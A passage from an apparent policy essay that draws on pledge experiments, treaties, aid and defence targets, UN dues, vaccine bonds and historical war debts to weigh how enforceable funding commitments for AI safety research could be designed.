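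Their 500 participants in Munich played in groups of four and earned about €20 each in about 90 minutes. In the main versions, players differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the common project. Anyone could stay out of the negotiations, and those who took part had three minutes to exchange proposals. Depending on the version, they could each choose their own contribution, agree unanimously on a separate figure for every player, or set a single minimum for all participants. The researchers ran each version both with and without enforcement. The table gives average promises and payments as a percentage of the level that would have earned the group the most.

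| What players negotiated | Promised, with enforcement | Paid, with enforcement | Promised, without enforcement | Paid, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own contributions | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| A separate figure for every player | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| One minimum for all participants | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

When players chose their own contributions, they promised more but paid less if their pledges were unenforceable than if they were enforceable. They paid only about half of what they had promised when the pledges were unenforceable. Most of the pledges that AI developers have made are also unenforceable.

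Players who negotiated a common minimum paid more than players who made individual promises, both with and without enforcement. They paid 52% without enforcement, while players with individual promises paid 45% even with it. Enforcement raised payments by 31 percentage points under a common minimum and by 11 under individual promises. The main difficulty with individual promises was reaching an agreement, which only 43% of those negotiations did under enforcement.

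The common minimum outperformed separate figures only when the players differed. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four identical, groups paid 57% under the common minimum and 58% when they negotiated separate figures, because an equal split was then obvious. Individual promises still did worse, at 41%. AI developers differ widely, which counts in favour of a common rule. But the experiment set one amount for everyone, and $100 million would be a much larger burden for a small developer than for Anthropic. A common percentage of revenue would be fairer. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that proportional rules might suit some funds better, but leave them to later research.

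The common minimum also gives the least willing participant a lot of power. A developer that wanted to wreck the fund could join the talks and propose a minimum of $1. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this problem for climate talks among 192 countries, and say it may be better to start with a small club of major players and use rewards and penalties to draw in others later.

Schmidt and Ockenfels cite some less controlled evidence that points the same way, including *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*. They caution that their own results don't prove that changing the negotiating style would increase cooperation in the real world.

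### Paying for people who come later

In all these games, the people who pay also share the benefit. Safety research may mostly benefit people who can never repay the developers that funded it. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this kind of situation in *Cooperating with the future*, using successive groups of five players, which they called generations. The players took part online, according to the Harvard Gazette (2014). Each generation received a pool of 100 units, from which every player could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next generation if the five took no more than 50 units in total; otherwise, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another.

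When players decided separately, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units, but one or two greedy players could still push the total above 50. Of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation, only four were still full, and by the fourth generation none were.

Hauser and colleagues then had each generation vote on how much to take, with every player receiving the median vote. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Three moderate players could now overrule two greedy ones, and more players were moderate, 88% compared with 68% without voting. Voting still worked fairly well when the researchers reduced the amount a generation could safely take, although each ten-point cut lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points.

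Far fewer pools survived when the vote bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' actual decisions to simulate 15 generations, and found that 1.5% of the pools lasted to the end under the partial vote, compared with 84% under the full vote.

Such a binding vote is closer to a statutory levy than to a pledge, because the losing side has to comply. The results may also exaggerate the harm a few defectors would do to a research fund. In the game, two greedy players could destroy the whole pool, whereas a developer that stops paying only shrinks the fund.

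Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues tested the effect of delay in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013). Players could keep their money now or contribute towards a target whose reward would arrive a day later, several weeks later or over several decades. Every group missed the target when the reward was spread over decades and went largely to future generations. A delay of several weeks reduced cooperation less. These results are discouraging for voluntary funding of research that may take decades to pay off. But safety research also has nearer benefits, and a fund might keep its contributors more easily if it supported some work they could use within a year.

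### From students to companies and states

The stakes in these experiments are low. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could leave with between nothing and €38.50, so keeping a promise cost them little. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that some people paid without enforcement because they don't like breaking promises. A chief executive may feel the same way, but also has to answer to investors and can share the blame for a default with a board and a finance department. A company facing a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars would therefore probably pay a smaller share than the 52% that players paid under an unenforced common minimum. However, employees and customers will know if a company defaults, which gives it a reason to pay that the anonymous students didn't have.

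Payments might fall further over time. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, contributions fell by about two percentage points per round over five rounds. But in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, players became more likely to bind themselves as they gained practice. Neither trend can be extended to ten annual payments, but together they suggest that groups are more likely to learn to cooperate when their members can't default.

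None of these experiments tests what happens when one person makes a promise and another has to keep it. The experiment by Hauser and colleagues comes closest, because new players arrive in every generation, but each generation holds its own vote and inherits no obligation. At OpenAI, people who hadn't made the 2023 compute pledge could later decide how much of it to deliver. An experiment could imitate this by replacing some players between the pledge and the payment. If the newcomers paid much less than the players who had made the pledge, a fund would have more reason to collect deposits before managers change.

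Real payers can also hide more than Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who saw exactly what everybody had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that countries state their climate pledges in such different terms that they are hard to compare. They also note that the temptation to free-ride generally grows with group size, while most of these games had only four or five players. There are few enough frontier developers for the comparison to be reasonable, but a treaty fund with 100 members would be very different.

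The deposit experiments also have an enforcer, the experimenter, even though they are meant to show how groups manage without one. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, says that penalties for sovereign states have to be both strong enough to deter default and credible. They are credible in a laboratory because the experimenter holds everybody's money, sees every contribution and can't be persuaded to bend the rules. A developer could dispute whether it had defaulted, ask a court to freeze the deposit, or go bankrupt and have its creditors claim the money. The experiments show how people behave when they believe they will lose their deposit if they default, so a real fund would first need a bank and a contract that made developers believe the same.

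## How often states and companies meet their long-term targets

Laboratory games end within an hour or two, but governments and companies have been setting themselves dated targets for decades. They have missed many of the targets that nobody could enforce, and companies have sometimes stopped mentioning theirs. It is harder to tell which terms affected whether targets were met, because the payers mostly chose the terms themselves.

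### Treaties with and without enforcement

The broadest evidence comes from treaties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, and pooled the results of 82 of them.

Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few seemed to do harm. A country that breaks a trade treaty can lose access to markets, whereas one that underpays a research fund can still benefit from research that others pay for, so an AI safety fund wouldn't share the success of trade treaties just because it involves money.

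Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared those with and without four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief on the study, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. The result suggests that published reports alone are a weak way to hold funders to their pledges. This is consistent with the pledge-and-review experiments, in which reviews raised promises more clearly than payments.

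The researchers listed enforcement among their planned comparisons in their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they didn't single it out after trying many other features. But states probably accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply anyway, so the treaties with enforcement might have done well without it.

Some studies found that countries that sign human rights treaties abuse rights more than others do. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu argues that this probably reflects which states sign rather than the treaties' effects. Difficulties like this have led some scholars to use experiments instead, according to *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties*.

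Other researchers are more optimistic about treaties that lack sanctions. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) argues that human rights law has improved rights in much of the world, largely because people use it to press their own governments. In *The Proof Is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) cite research that associates better human rights practices with states' reporting to monitoring bodies. Reporting can work in countries with an active press and opposition even if its average effect across all countries is zero.

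Hoffman and colleagues' pooled figures are also a better guide to whether an effect exists than to how big it is. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted them all to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small dataset.

Treaties seemed to have their largest effects around the time of signing. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says that studies of ratification found much smaller effects and studies of entry into force found none. He attributes this pattern to social pressure during negotiations. States may also sign once they have already decided to change. Under either explanation, good contributions in a fund's first year are little evidence that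 it will be paid in its ninth.

### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

Companies' climate targets are more like AI developers' pledges, because each company sets its own. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of those targets are at risk.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets ran out in 2020. They used the firms' own reports to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies, and kept only targets that lasted more than three years and covered most of a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. The results were as follows:

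| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that they had met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported a miss | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on the target before it fell due | 320 | 31% |

Of the firms that reported an outcome, 88% met their target, but another 320 did not report one. Among those 320, 63% of the firms that had promised an absolute cut in emissions, and whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out, would have missed. If the same share holds for all 320, about 28% of the whole sample missed its target, more than three times the share that reported missing it.

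Some firms had better reasons for dropping a target, since they replaced it with a more ambitious one. Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its accounts when the year came, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), but by then the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045. Such a replacement may be a real improvement, but it also means that no target ever falls due.

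The success rate is also generous because the study counted a firm with several targets as successful if it met one and missed none, even if it had stopped reporting on another. The study left out firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on the firms' share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of press coverage or the scores that rating agencies give for environmental performance. Announcing the targets, however, had improved both press coverage and scores, which makes this an example of the time inconsistency problem.

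The press covered only three of the 88 reported failures, and all three firms had admitted theirs in their sustainability reports. Two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, were named in headlines about the failure, and their shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected over the following days. These two cases are weak evidence that firms had reason to keep quiet about missed targets.

Mandatory environmental disclosure didn't stop firms from letting their targets disappear. About a third of firms in countries that require disclosure did so, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it, or that firms elsewhere may be reporting successes that a check would show to be false. A rule requiring payers to report on their targets would need to include those they have withdrawn.

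An emissions target is harder to keep than a funding commitment, because emissions depend on technology, suppliers and customers, while a company that has the cash can pay what it promised. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how companies treat promises once the deadline has passed than about how many would keep a funding commitment.

### The aid target of 0.7% of national income

In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to make their best efforts to give 0.7% of national income in development aid by the middle of the decade. More than fifty years later, most still give less than that. The United States never accepted the target.

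The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks how much aid donors give. The donors on its Development Assistance Committee gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figure was 0.34%, according to an OECD press release (2026). Meeting the 0.7% target in 2025 would have required about $470 billion. Only Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%) exceeded it.

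| Year | Change in the committee's aid, after inflation | UK aid as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +4.0% | 0.70% |
| 2021 | +8.1% | 0.50% |
| 2022 | +16.8% | 0.51% |
| 2023 | +1.0% | 0.58% |
| 2024 | −6.1% | 0.50% |
| 2025 | −23.1% | about 0.44% |

The last UK figure is an estimate from the 10.8% real fall in British aid that the OECD reports.

The cuts don't follow the donors' ability to pay. Aid rose in 2020, when their economies shrank by about 4%, and fell by almost a quarter in 2025, when they grew by 1.7%. Tying a target to national income keeps it affordable but doesn't make governments willing to pay. The United States cut its aid by 57% in 2025, which accounted for three-quarters of that year's fall. The OECD expects donors to cut a further 5.8% in 2026.

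The totals also depend on what counts as aid. Donors may include some of the cost of housing refugees at home, which came to $23 billion in 2025. Without it, the committee's members gave about 0.23% of their income. Britain spent more than a quarter of its aid budget on these costs in 2022. The DAC-CSO Reference Group, which speaks for civil society groups, complains in *Rich countries slash development aid in a short-sighted move* that donors have "repurposed" aid as well as cutting it.

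The rules for counting loans also affect the headline figure. Since 2018 it has included only a loan's "grant equivalent", the part that amounts to a gift after allowing for future repayments. Before that, donors counted the cash they lent and subtracted repayments when they arrived. The change raises the 2025 total by only 1.6%, but it makes Japan's aid 20% higher and Canada's 28.5% lower. If a promise doesn't specify the counting rules, the amount counted towards it can therefore change even when donors pay the same.

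### Why the British law did not stop the cuts

Britain went further than most donors and put the target into law. The International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015 required the responsible minister to ensure that Britain met the 0.7% target every year. The government cut aid to about 0.5% in 2021, even though the Act was still in force.

The Act gave nobody a claim to the money. If Britain missed the target, the minister had to send Parliament a statement explaining why, with reference to the economy, the public finances or events abroad. The statement also had to describe how the government planned to meet the target the following year. This was the only way the Act provided to hold the government to its duty. Under the Act, missing the target didn't make anything the government did unlawful.

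Some lawyers argued that the statement was meant for accidental misses and that ministers couldn't plan to miss the target without changing the law. Ministers first said they would legislate, then decided they didn't need to. In July 2021 the House of Commons voted by 333 to 298 for a plan to return to 0.7%, with no fixed date, once the government was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and its underlying debt was falling. In February 2025 a Labour government announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence.

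Even a stronger remedy could have been removed later, because one Parliament can't bind the next. A new majority can repeal or amend almost any Act with an ordinary vote, even one that claims to be permanent. The reason is democratic: if today's legislators could fix spending for thirty years, later voters would have little left to decide.

Even so, a right to sue for the money might have given some protection. The government would then have had to take a bill through both houses, where opponents could have delayed or amended it. Its majority of 35 votes was not comfortable for a government that had won the last election by 80 seats. Ministers chose to avoid a bill, which suggests they expected one to be politically difficult.

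Governments can bind themselves more tightly by other means, though none is completely secure. Constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws, but in March 2025 Germany's parliament voted by the required two-thirds majority to exempt most defence spending from a constitutional limit on borrowing. A government that signs a contract can still change the law, but may then have to pay damages. Britain has made long-term pledges to the vaccine finance facility, which borrows against them so that the money can be spent before later governments can reconsider.

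The law may still have helped. Britain met the target every year from 2013 to 2020. But it had reached 0.7% two years before the Act, when all the main parties supported the target, so the law could have been a result of that support rather than a reason the money kept coming. The law didn't keep spending at 0.7% once that support ended.

### NATO's defence spending targets

At a summit in Wales in September 2014, NATO members that spent less than 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence agreed to "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. The target covers what each member spends on its own defence, not payments into a shared fund, and there was no penalty for missing it.

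Progress was slow until the end of the decade. NATO counted three members at or above 2% in 2014, seven in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 22 of 32 in 2024. In August 2025 it estimated that every member with armed forces would reach 2% that year. This is a much better record than that of the aid target, although nearly a third of the members were late.

A percentage of GDP is an imperfect measure of effort. Greece was one of the three that met the target in 2014, after an economic collapse had shrunk its GDP by about a quarter. NATO also counts military pensions and some paramilitary police, which add less to a country's defences than new equipment would. In 2016 a committee of British MPs found that Britain had met the target in 2015 only because it had begun counting items, such as war pensions, that NATO's rules allowed but Britain had previously left out.

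The next target leaves more room for such disputes. At The Hague in June 2025, members agreed to spend 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence, while up to 1.5% can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure, securing computer networks and building up the defence industry. Direct contributions to Ukraine's defence also count. Italian officials soon discussed whether a bridge to Sicily could qualify, and Spain said it could meet its military obligations with about 2.1%. The new agreement improves on the old one by requiring annual plans that show a credible path to the target and by scheduling a review in 2029.

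The rise in spending doesn't show that unenforced pledges work, because Russia's attacks on Ukraine may also have driven it. Russia annexed Crimea six months before the Wales summit and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. European members and Canada together raised their spending from about 1.4% of GDP in 2014 to between 1.6% and 1.7% in 2021, then to about 2% in 2024. The pledge was the same throughout, so it can't explain why spending rose faster after the invasion.

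Countries closer to Russia also tended to spend more. By 2024 Poland was spending about 4% of GDP on defence and Estonia more than 3%, while Spain, which had made the same promise, spent about 1.3%. Sweden and Finland had never signed the pledge, but they began to spend more before they joined NATO.

The pledge probably did influence the members that felt less threatened. NATO's 2025 estimates put Spain, Belgium, Portugal, Italy and Canada within a hundredth of a percentage point of 2%. These five governments were aiming for 2%, since fear of Russia wouldn't have led them all to choose almost the same figure. Some may have adjusted their accounting to hit the target. By then Donald Trump had threatened not to defend members that spent too little, so missing the target carried something like a penalty.

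Given the evidence above, I think the threat from Russia explains most of the increase, and the pledge mainly set the point at which reluctant members could stop.

### The $100 billion climate finance goal

In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with climate change. They later extended the goal to 2025. Unlike the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the promise didn't give each donor country a share of the total, so a donor could blame the others for any shortfall and nobody could prove it wrong.

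The OECD keeps the official totals for this goal too. Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, estimates how much the support was really worth.

| Year | OECD total | Oxfam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $21–24.5 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | – |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $28–35 billion |

According to OECD figures, donors reached the goal two years late. They fell about $27 billion short over the first two years and exceeded the goal by about $16 billion in the third, leaving a total shortfall of about $11 billion at the end of 2022.

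Oxfam's estimates are so much lower mainly because it counts loans differently. The OECD's climate total includes a loan at its full value, even if the borrower has to repay it with interest, while Oxfam counts only the part that amounts to a gift. Oxfam also thinks donors exaggerate how much some projects have to do with climate, and it leaves out private investment, which made up about $22 billion of the OECD's total for 2022.

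Both totals are defensible. The 2009 promise was to "mobilise" money from public and private sources, and a loan does that. But a country that borrows $100 million for a sea wall and repays it hasn't received $100 million of help. Oxfam's method better measures what donors gave up, and it resembles the one the OECD itself uses for aid. The negotiators could have avoided much of the argument by choosing a method of counting in 2009.

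The goal was not indexed to inflation either. US consumer prices rose by about 36% between 2009, when donors made the promise, and 2022, when they reached $100 billion, so that sum was worth about $73 billion in 2009 dollars.

Governments meeting in Baku in 2024 agreed on a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on everyone involved to work towards $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. The $300 billion goal again mixes public and private money and gives no country its own share. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and there is no rule for which remaining donors should cover what it might have paid.

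### United Nations dues

The UN's regular budget avoids most of these faults. The UN Charter requires members to pay the shares the General Assembly assigns them. The Assembly revises these shares, known as the scale of assessments, every three years. It starts from each country's national income, averaged over several years, and reduces the shares of poor and heavily indebted countries. No member pays more than 22% of the budget or less than 0.001%.

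The formula adjusts countries' shares as the world economy changes. China paid about 1% of the budget in 2000 and owes about 20% for 2025 to 2027, close to the 22% that the United States owes. A fund for AI safety could use a similar scale to raise a developer's share when its revenue grew faster than its rivals', without needing a new commitment from it.

Most UN members pay in full, though often late. They owed the regular budget $330 million at the end of 2022, $859 million at the end of 2023, $760 million at the end of 2024 and a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, equal to about 42% of that year's budget. In early February 2026, UN officials said the United States owed about $2.2 billion, including its bill for 2026. This was more than 95% of the total owed.

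Members and the UN sometimes disagree about what is owed. Since the 1990s, US law has generally capped the country's share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, while the UN has charged it more. The UN records the difference as arrears, but the United States has not accepted that it owes the money. Arrears also look worse for part of each year because dues are payable in January and the United States has usually paid in the autumn or later.

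Article 19 of the UN Charter sets the penalty for non-payment. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly decides that the member couldn't help falling behind. A member can therefore miss its first annual payment without penalty.

The penalty sometimes gets states to pay. Iran lost its vote because US sanctions made it hard to transfer funds, and got it back in January 2022 after South Korea paid about $18 million of Iran's dues from frozen Iranian money. The United States came close to losing its vote in 1999 and paid in December to keep it. This is some evidence that even a powerful country cares about the penalty, but the United States paid only enough to avoid it.

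Congress had made much of the remaining money conditional on changes that included a lower US share, and in December 2000 the Assembly cut the maximum share, which the United States paid, from 25% to 22%. The other members preferred a smaller regular US payment to a long dispute, much as the renegotiation objection predicts.

In an earlier case, the Assembly did not enforce the rule. By 1964 the Soviet Union's arrears had passed the two-year limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping operations it opposed. The United States wanted the Assembly to apply Article 19 and suspend the Soviet vote. Other members feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN, so the Assembly avoided formal votes for almost the whole session, and in 1965 the United States gave up. When members have to apply a penalty themselves, it is weakest against the payer whose departure would hurt them most.

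### What comparing the records cannot show

Most UN members pay their assessed contributions, while only four donors meet the target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. This may be because the contributions are far smaller, rather than because assessments work better than targets. The United States owes about $0.8 billion a year to the UN's regular budget, while meeting the aid target would take more than $200 billion.

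Payers also choose the promises they make. Norway gives more than 0.7% because its voters and parties have long supported aid, and it would probably have done so without a UN resolution. Countries that expect to keep a promise are more willing to accept precise terms and penalties, so strict terms can coincide with good payment even if the terms have no effect. Statisticians can adjust for a country's income or geography much more easily than for its government's intention to pay.

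A long list of countries can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In 2025 the United States caused most of the fall in aid and most of the rise in UN arrears, and it was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. All three followed from one election, so they are not independent evidence that three different designs failed. The record of a fund with five developers would be even harder to interpret, because a single change of chief executive could determine whether the fund appeared to work.

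## State payments that ran for decades

Four long-running payment schemes show what individual governments did when a payment became difficult. They are the vaccine finance facility, Britain's loan from the United States after the Second World War, Germany's debts after the First World War and the fund that protects the ozone layer. Each either lasted through crises and changes of government or collapsed because of them.

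### Vaccine bonds

Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries, gets part of its money from the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a charity set up in Britain in 2006. Donor governments sign grants with fixed payment dates over up to 20 years. IFFIm sells bonds to investors, passes the money to Gavi and repays the investors as the donors pay. Some US states have used the same method, called securitisation, to raise money against payments they expect from tobacco companies.

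A small example shows how it turns future payments into money now. Suppose five developers each promise a research fund $20 million a year for ten years, starting a year from today. If investors want a return of 5% a year, the ten yearly payments of $100 million are worth

100/1.05 + 100/1.05² + … + 100/1.05¹⁰ ≈ $772 million today.

The fund shouldn't borrow all of that, because a developer might default. IFFIm's limit at the end of 2025 was 76.2% of the present value of its grants. At that limit, the research fund could borrow $588 million immediately and would owe its bondholders $76.2 million a year.

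| Developers that never pay | Money arriving each year | Owed to bondholders each year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $76.2 million | $23.8 million left for more research |
| 1 | $80 million | $76.2 million | $3.8 million left for more research |
| 2 | $60 million | $76.2 million | Bondholders lose $16.2 million a year |

In all three cases the researchers already have their $588 million. Securitisation therefore deals with time inconsistency by moving the risk of default from researchers to investors, who charge for taking it. If investors doubted that the developers would pay and wanted a return of 10% a year, the same ten payments would be worth only $614 million, and the fund could borrow about $468 million against them.

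IFFIm's investors do take this risk. IFFIm's *Global Debt Issuance Programme* (2025), the prospectus for its bonds, warns that neither the donors nor Gavi guarantees them. If IFFIm's assets don't cover what it owes, the bondholders share the loss. Gavi also bears some risk, because IFFIm can postpone its grants to Gavi if it needs the cash for other obligations.

The biggest danger is that one large donor stops paying. Britain owes about 42% of the money donors have yet to pay. At the end of 2025, IFFIm's bond debt, net of its cash and investments, equalled 60.3% of the present value of the grants donors still owed it, so a complete British default would leave the remaining grants worth slightly less than the debt.

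### Who pays IFFIm, and what it costs

Donors have paid IFFIm reliably. IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025) reports that donors had paid it $6 billion by the end of 2025. Some donors occasionally paid late, but the report describes these delays as administrative and too small to matter. Donors had paid 11 of their 32 grants in full. Italy signed a €473 million grant in 2006 and paid all of it, despite the eurozone debt crisis and a succession of nine prime ministers.

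Britain offers the best comparison because its government made different kinds of promises. Nobody had a legal claim to the aid that ministers cut in 2021. Donors to IFFIm promise their payments to Gavi, which transfers its legal right to receive them to IFFIm, and each donor formally confirms that its grant is legally binding. In 2025, British aid fell by about 11% after inflation, while IFFIm's receipts from all its donors fell from $521 million to $516 million.

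The contrast suggests that a promise is safer when it names a creditor and when breaking it would damage the payer's credit, but it doesn't prove that the legal form made the difference. IFFIm's payments are small compared with an aid budget, so a minister can honour them and cut something else. Default would also worry the investors who lend to the government itself, which may be a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit.

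The arrangement also lets ministers commit their successors to payments. In June 2022 a Conservative government promised IFFIm £461 million, with the first payment due in October 2026, when Labour was in power, and the last in October 2029.

Donors may reduce their payments to IFFIm only if countries on a fixed list fall into prolonged arrears to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The list has 71 countries, each with a weight between 0.5% and 5%, and donors may cut each payment by the weight of every country in prolonged arrears. Bangladesh and Nigeria each count for 5%, so if both were in prolonged arrears, a $100 million payment could fall to $90 million. Once a country clears its arrears, later payments go back up.

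When IFFIm started, it expected this clause to reduce the value of the grants by 17.6%. By the end of 2025 the estimate was 4.6%, and no country on the list was in prolonged arrears. The clause is a good model for an exit term because a donor can't easily trigger it.

IFFIm has borrowed cheaply, paying an average of 0.36 percentage points above a standard US overnight interest rate over its lifetime. Its donors would have paid 0.26 points above the same rate if they had borrowed the money themselves, so the scheme costs about $1 million more a year for every $1 billion borrowed. IFFIm also has to hold enough cash and investments to cover a year of debt payments, which came to $1.1 billion at the end of 2025, so it can't pass on everything it raises straight away.

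Donors to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation could have borrowed the money more cheaply themselves, but the borrowing would have counted as public debt. The Center for Global Development's *Eurostat on IFF for Immunization* (2005) reported a ruling by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, that governments could record their promises as spending when they made each payment, rather than as debt when they signed. ODI's *Pilot IFF gets go ahead* explains that counting everything at the start would effectively have removed the benefit of the scheme. The ruling made it easier for ministers to sign but made the cost less visible to voters.

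A company might not get the same treatment. US accounting rules generally require a company to record an unconditional promise to give as an expense when it makes the promise, not when it pays. A developer that signed a binding ten-year grant could therefore report a large expense in the first year, which might lead it to make a vaguer pledge instead.

Securitisation suits safety research if early work is worth more than later work, as it is in Gan's model of compute, but it doesn't create extra money. If researchers spend most of the fund in its first three years, little will be left for problems that appear in year eight unless donors make new promises. IFFIm recorded no new grants in 2024 or 2025, although donors promised it another $767 million at a summit in June 2025.

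### Britain's right to postpone

Britain's post-war loan from the United States shows how a payer can miss payments without breaking its promise. The two governments signed the terms in December 1945, and the UK Government's *Financial Agreement* (1946) sets them out. The United States offered a credit line of $3.75 billion at 2% interest, which Britain agreed to repay in 50 yearly instalments starting on 31 December 1951. The instalments were equal, apart from a tiny adjustment to the last, and came to about $119 million each on the full sum. Britain also owed the United States around $600 million for wartime supplies, bringing the total to the $4.33 billion that newspapers usually report.

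Only the US government could demand payment, and no court was likely to make Britain pay. But Britain had reason to pay, because it needed American support for its currency and defence and would want to borrow again.

The original agreement offered only limited relief in bad years. Britain could ask the United States to cancel a year's interest if Britain found that the state of its reserves made this necessary and the IMF certified that its average export income over the previous five years was below the cost of its pre-war imports, adjusted for prices. Britain would still have had to repay the principal. In the first year, interest made up about $75 million of the $119 million instalment, so a waiver would have left $44 million to pay.

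Britain also couldn't ask for a waiver unless it cut its payments on certain debts to other countries. This stopped it from using American leniency to pay its other creditors. Similarly, a funding commitment for AI safety could let a developer postpone a payment only if it also suspended dividends and share buybacks.

The waiver formula proved hard to apply, and in 1957 the two governments replaced it with a right to postpone a limited number of whole instalments. The agreement already allowed either government to ask to reconsider the terms if currency market conditions justified it. Postponement was also fairer to the lender than a waiver, because Britain still had to pay eventually.

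Britain postponed the payments due in 1956, 1957, 1964, 1965, 1968 and 1976. *Britain pays off final instalment of US loan* reports that the government cited exchange-rate conditions and the state of its foreign currency reserves. The dates fit that explanation, since the first two followed the Suez crisis, when Britain's invasion of Egypt led to a run on the pound, and the others fell during or soon after sterling crises. Britain's creditor had granted it the right to postpone under the revised terms, although NZ Herald says that Britain "failed to make any payments" on these six occasions.

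The final payment of about $83 million went to the United States on 29 December 2006. The agreement set the first instalment for 1951, which fits the record better than the 1950 date in some press accounts. Fifty annual payments from 1951 would have ended in 2000, and the six postponements moved the end to 2006.

Britain repaid $7.5 billion in all, according to History News Network. Fifty instalments on $4.33 billion would have come to about $6.9 billion, so postponing payments added roughly $600 million. This was a good deal for Britain, because postponed payments accrued interest at 2% when market rates were often much higher. A payer with an unlimited right to postpone on those terms would have had every reason to do so each year, so the cap on postponements mattered. Britain didn't use all the postponements it was allowed.

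Inflation also made the payments easier to meet. US consumer prices rose almost eightfold between 1951 and 2006, so the last payment was worth only about $11 million in 1951 dollars.

In 1923, Britain agreed to repay its First World War debt to the United States over 62 years, but it stopped paying in 1934, when it still owed about $4.4 billion. Other countries owed Britain even more from the same war and had stopped paying it. Both sets of debts remain unsettled. Britain's economy grew for most of the later loan's term, whereas the Great Depression hit during the earlier one, so the right to postpone payments probably isn't the main reason the outcomes differed.

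### Germany's debts from 1921 to 2010

Some First World War debts depended on others being paid. Germany owed reparations to Britain, France and other countries, which relied on that money to repay the United States. If Germany stopped paying, these countries had a reason to stop as well.

The four main agreements on Germany's debts had very different terms:

| Agreement | What Germany had to pay | What happened |
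|---|---|---|
| London schedule, 1921 | A nominal total of 132 billion gold marks, through yearly payments of 2 billion plus 26% of the value of exports | Germany soon fell behind |
| Dawes Plan, 1924 | 1 billion marks a year, rising to 2.5 billion, with no end date | Germany paid, while borrowing heavily abroad |
| Young Plan, 1930 | About 2 billion marks a year on average, until 1988 | Payments stopped in 1931 |
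| London agreement, 1953 | About half of the roughly 30 billion Deutschmarks that creditors claimed | West Germany paid on time |

Of the 132 billion in the first agreement, 50 billion was the serious demand. Germany would owe the other 82 billion only if its economy became strong enough, which few of the negotiators expected. The larger total let Allied politicians tell voters that Germany would pay for the war.

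The schedule tied what Germany owed to its exports, which worked against payment. Germany needed exports to earn foreign currency, but every extra 100 marks of exports added 26 marks to its bill. The creditors had fixed the mark's value in gold for these payments, so Germany couldn't reduce the debt through inflation, as Britain later did unintentionally.

The creditors could also punish default with military occupation, which no AI safety fund could do. When Germany failed to deliver enough timber and coal, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its industrial heartland, in January 1923. Workers there refused to cooperate, and the German government printed money to support them, which turned high inflation into hyperinflation. France also spent heavily on the occupation and lost goodwill, and the franc fell. The occupation was too expensive to keep up, so in 1924 the creditors accepted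 lower payments under the Dawes Plan, and Germany ended up with better terms after defaulting.

Under the Dawes Plan, Germany paid reparations in marks into an account in Berlin, and an American official, Parker Gilbert, decided how much to convert into foreign currency. If conversion endangered the mark, he could hold the money back. Germany met its obligations under the plan for five years, but foreign investors lent it more than it paid out over that period.

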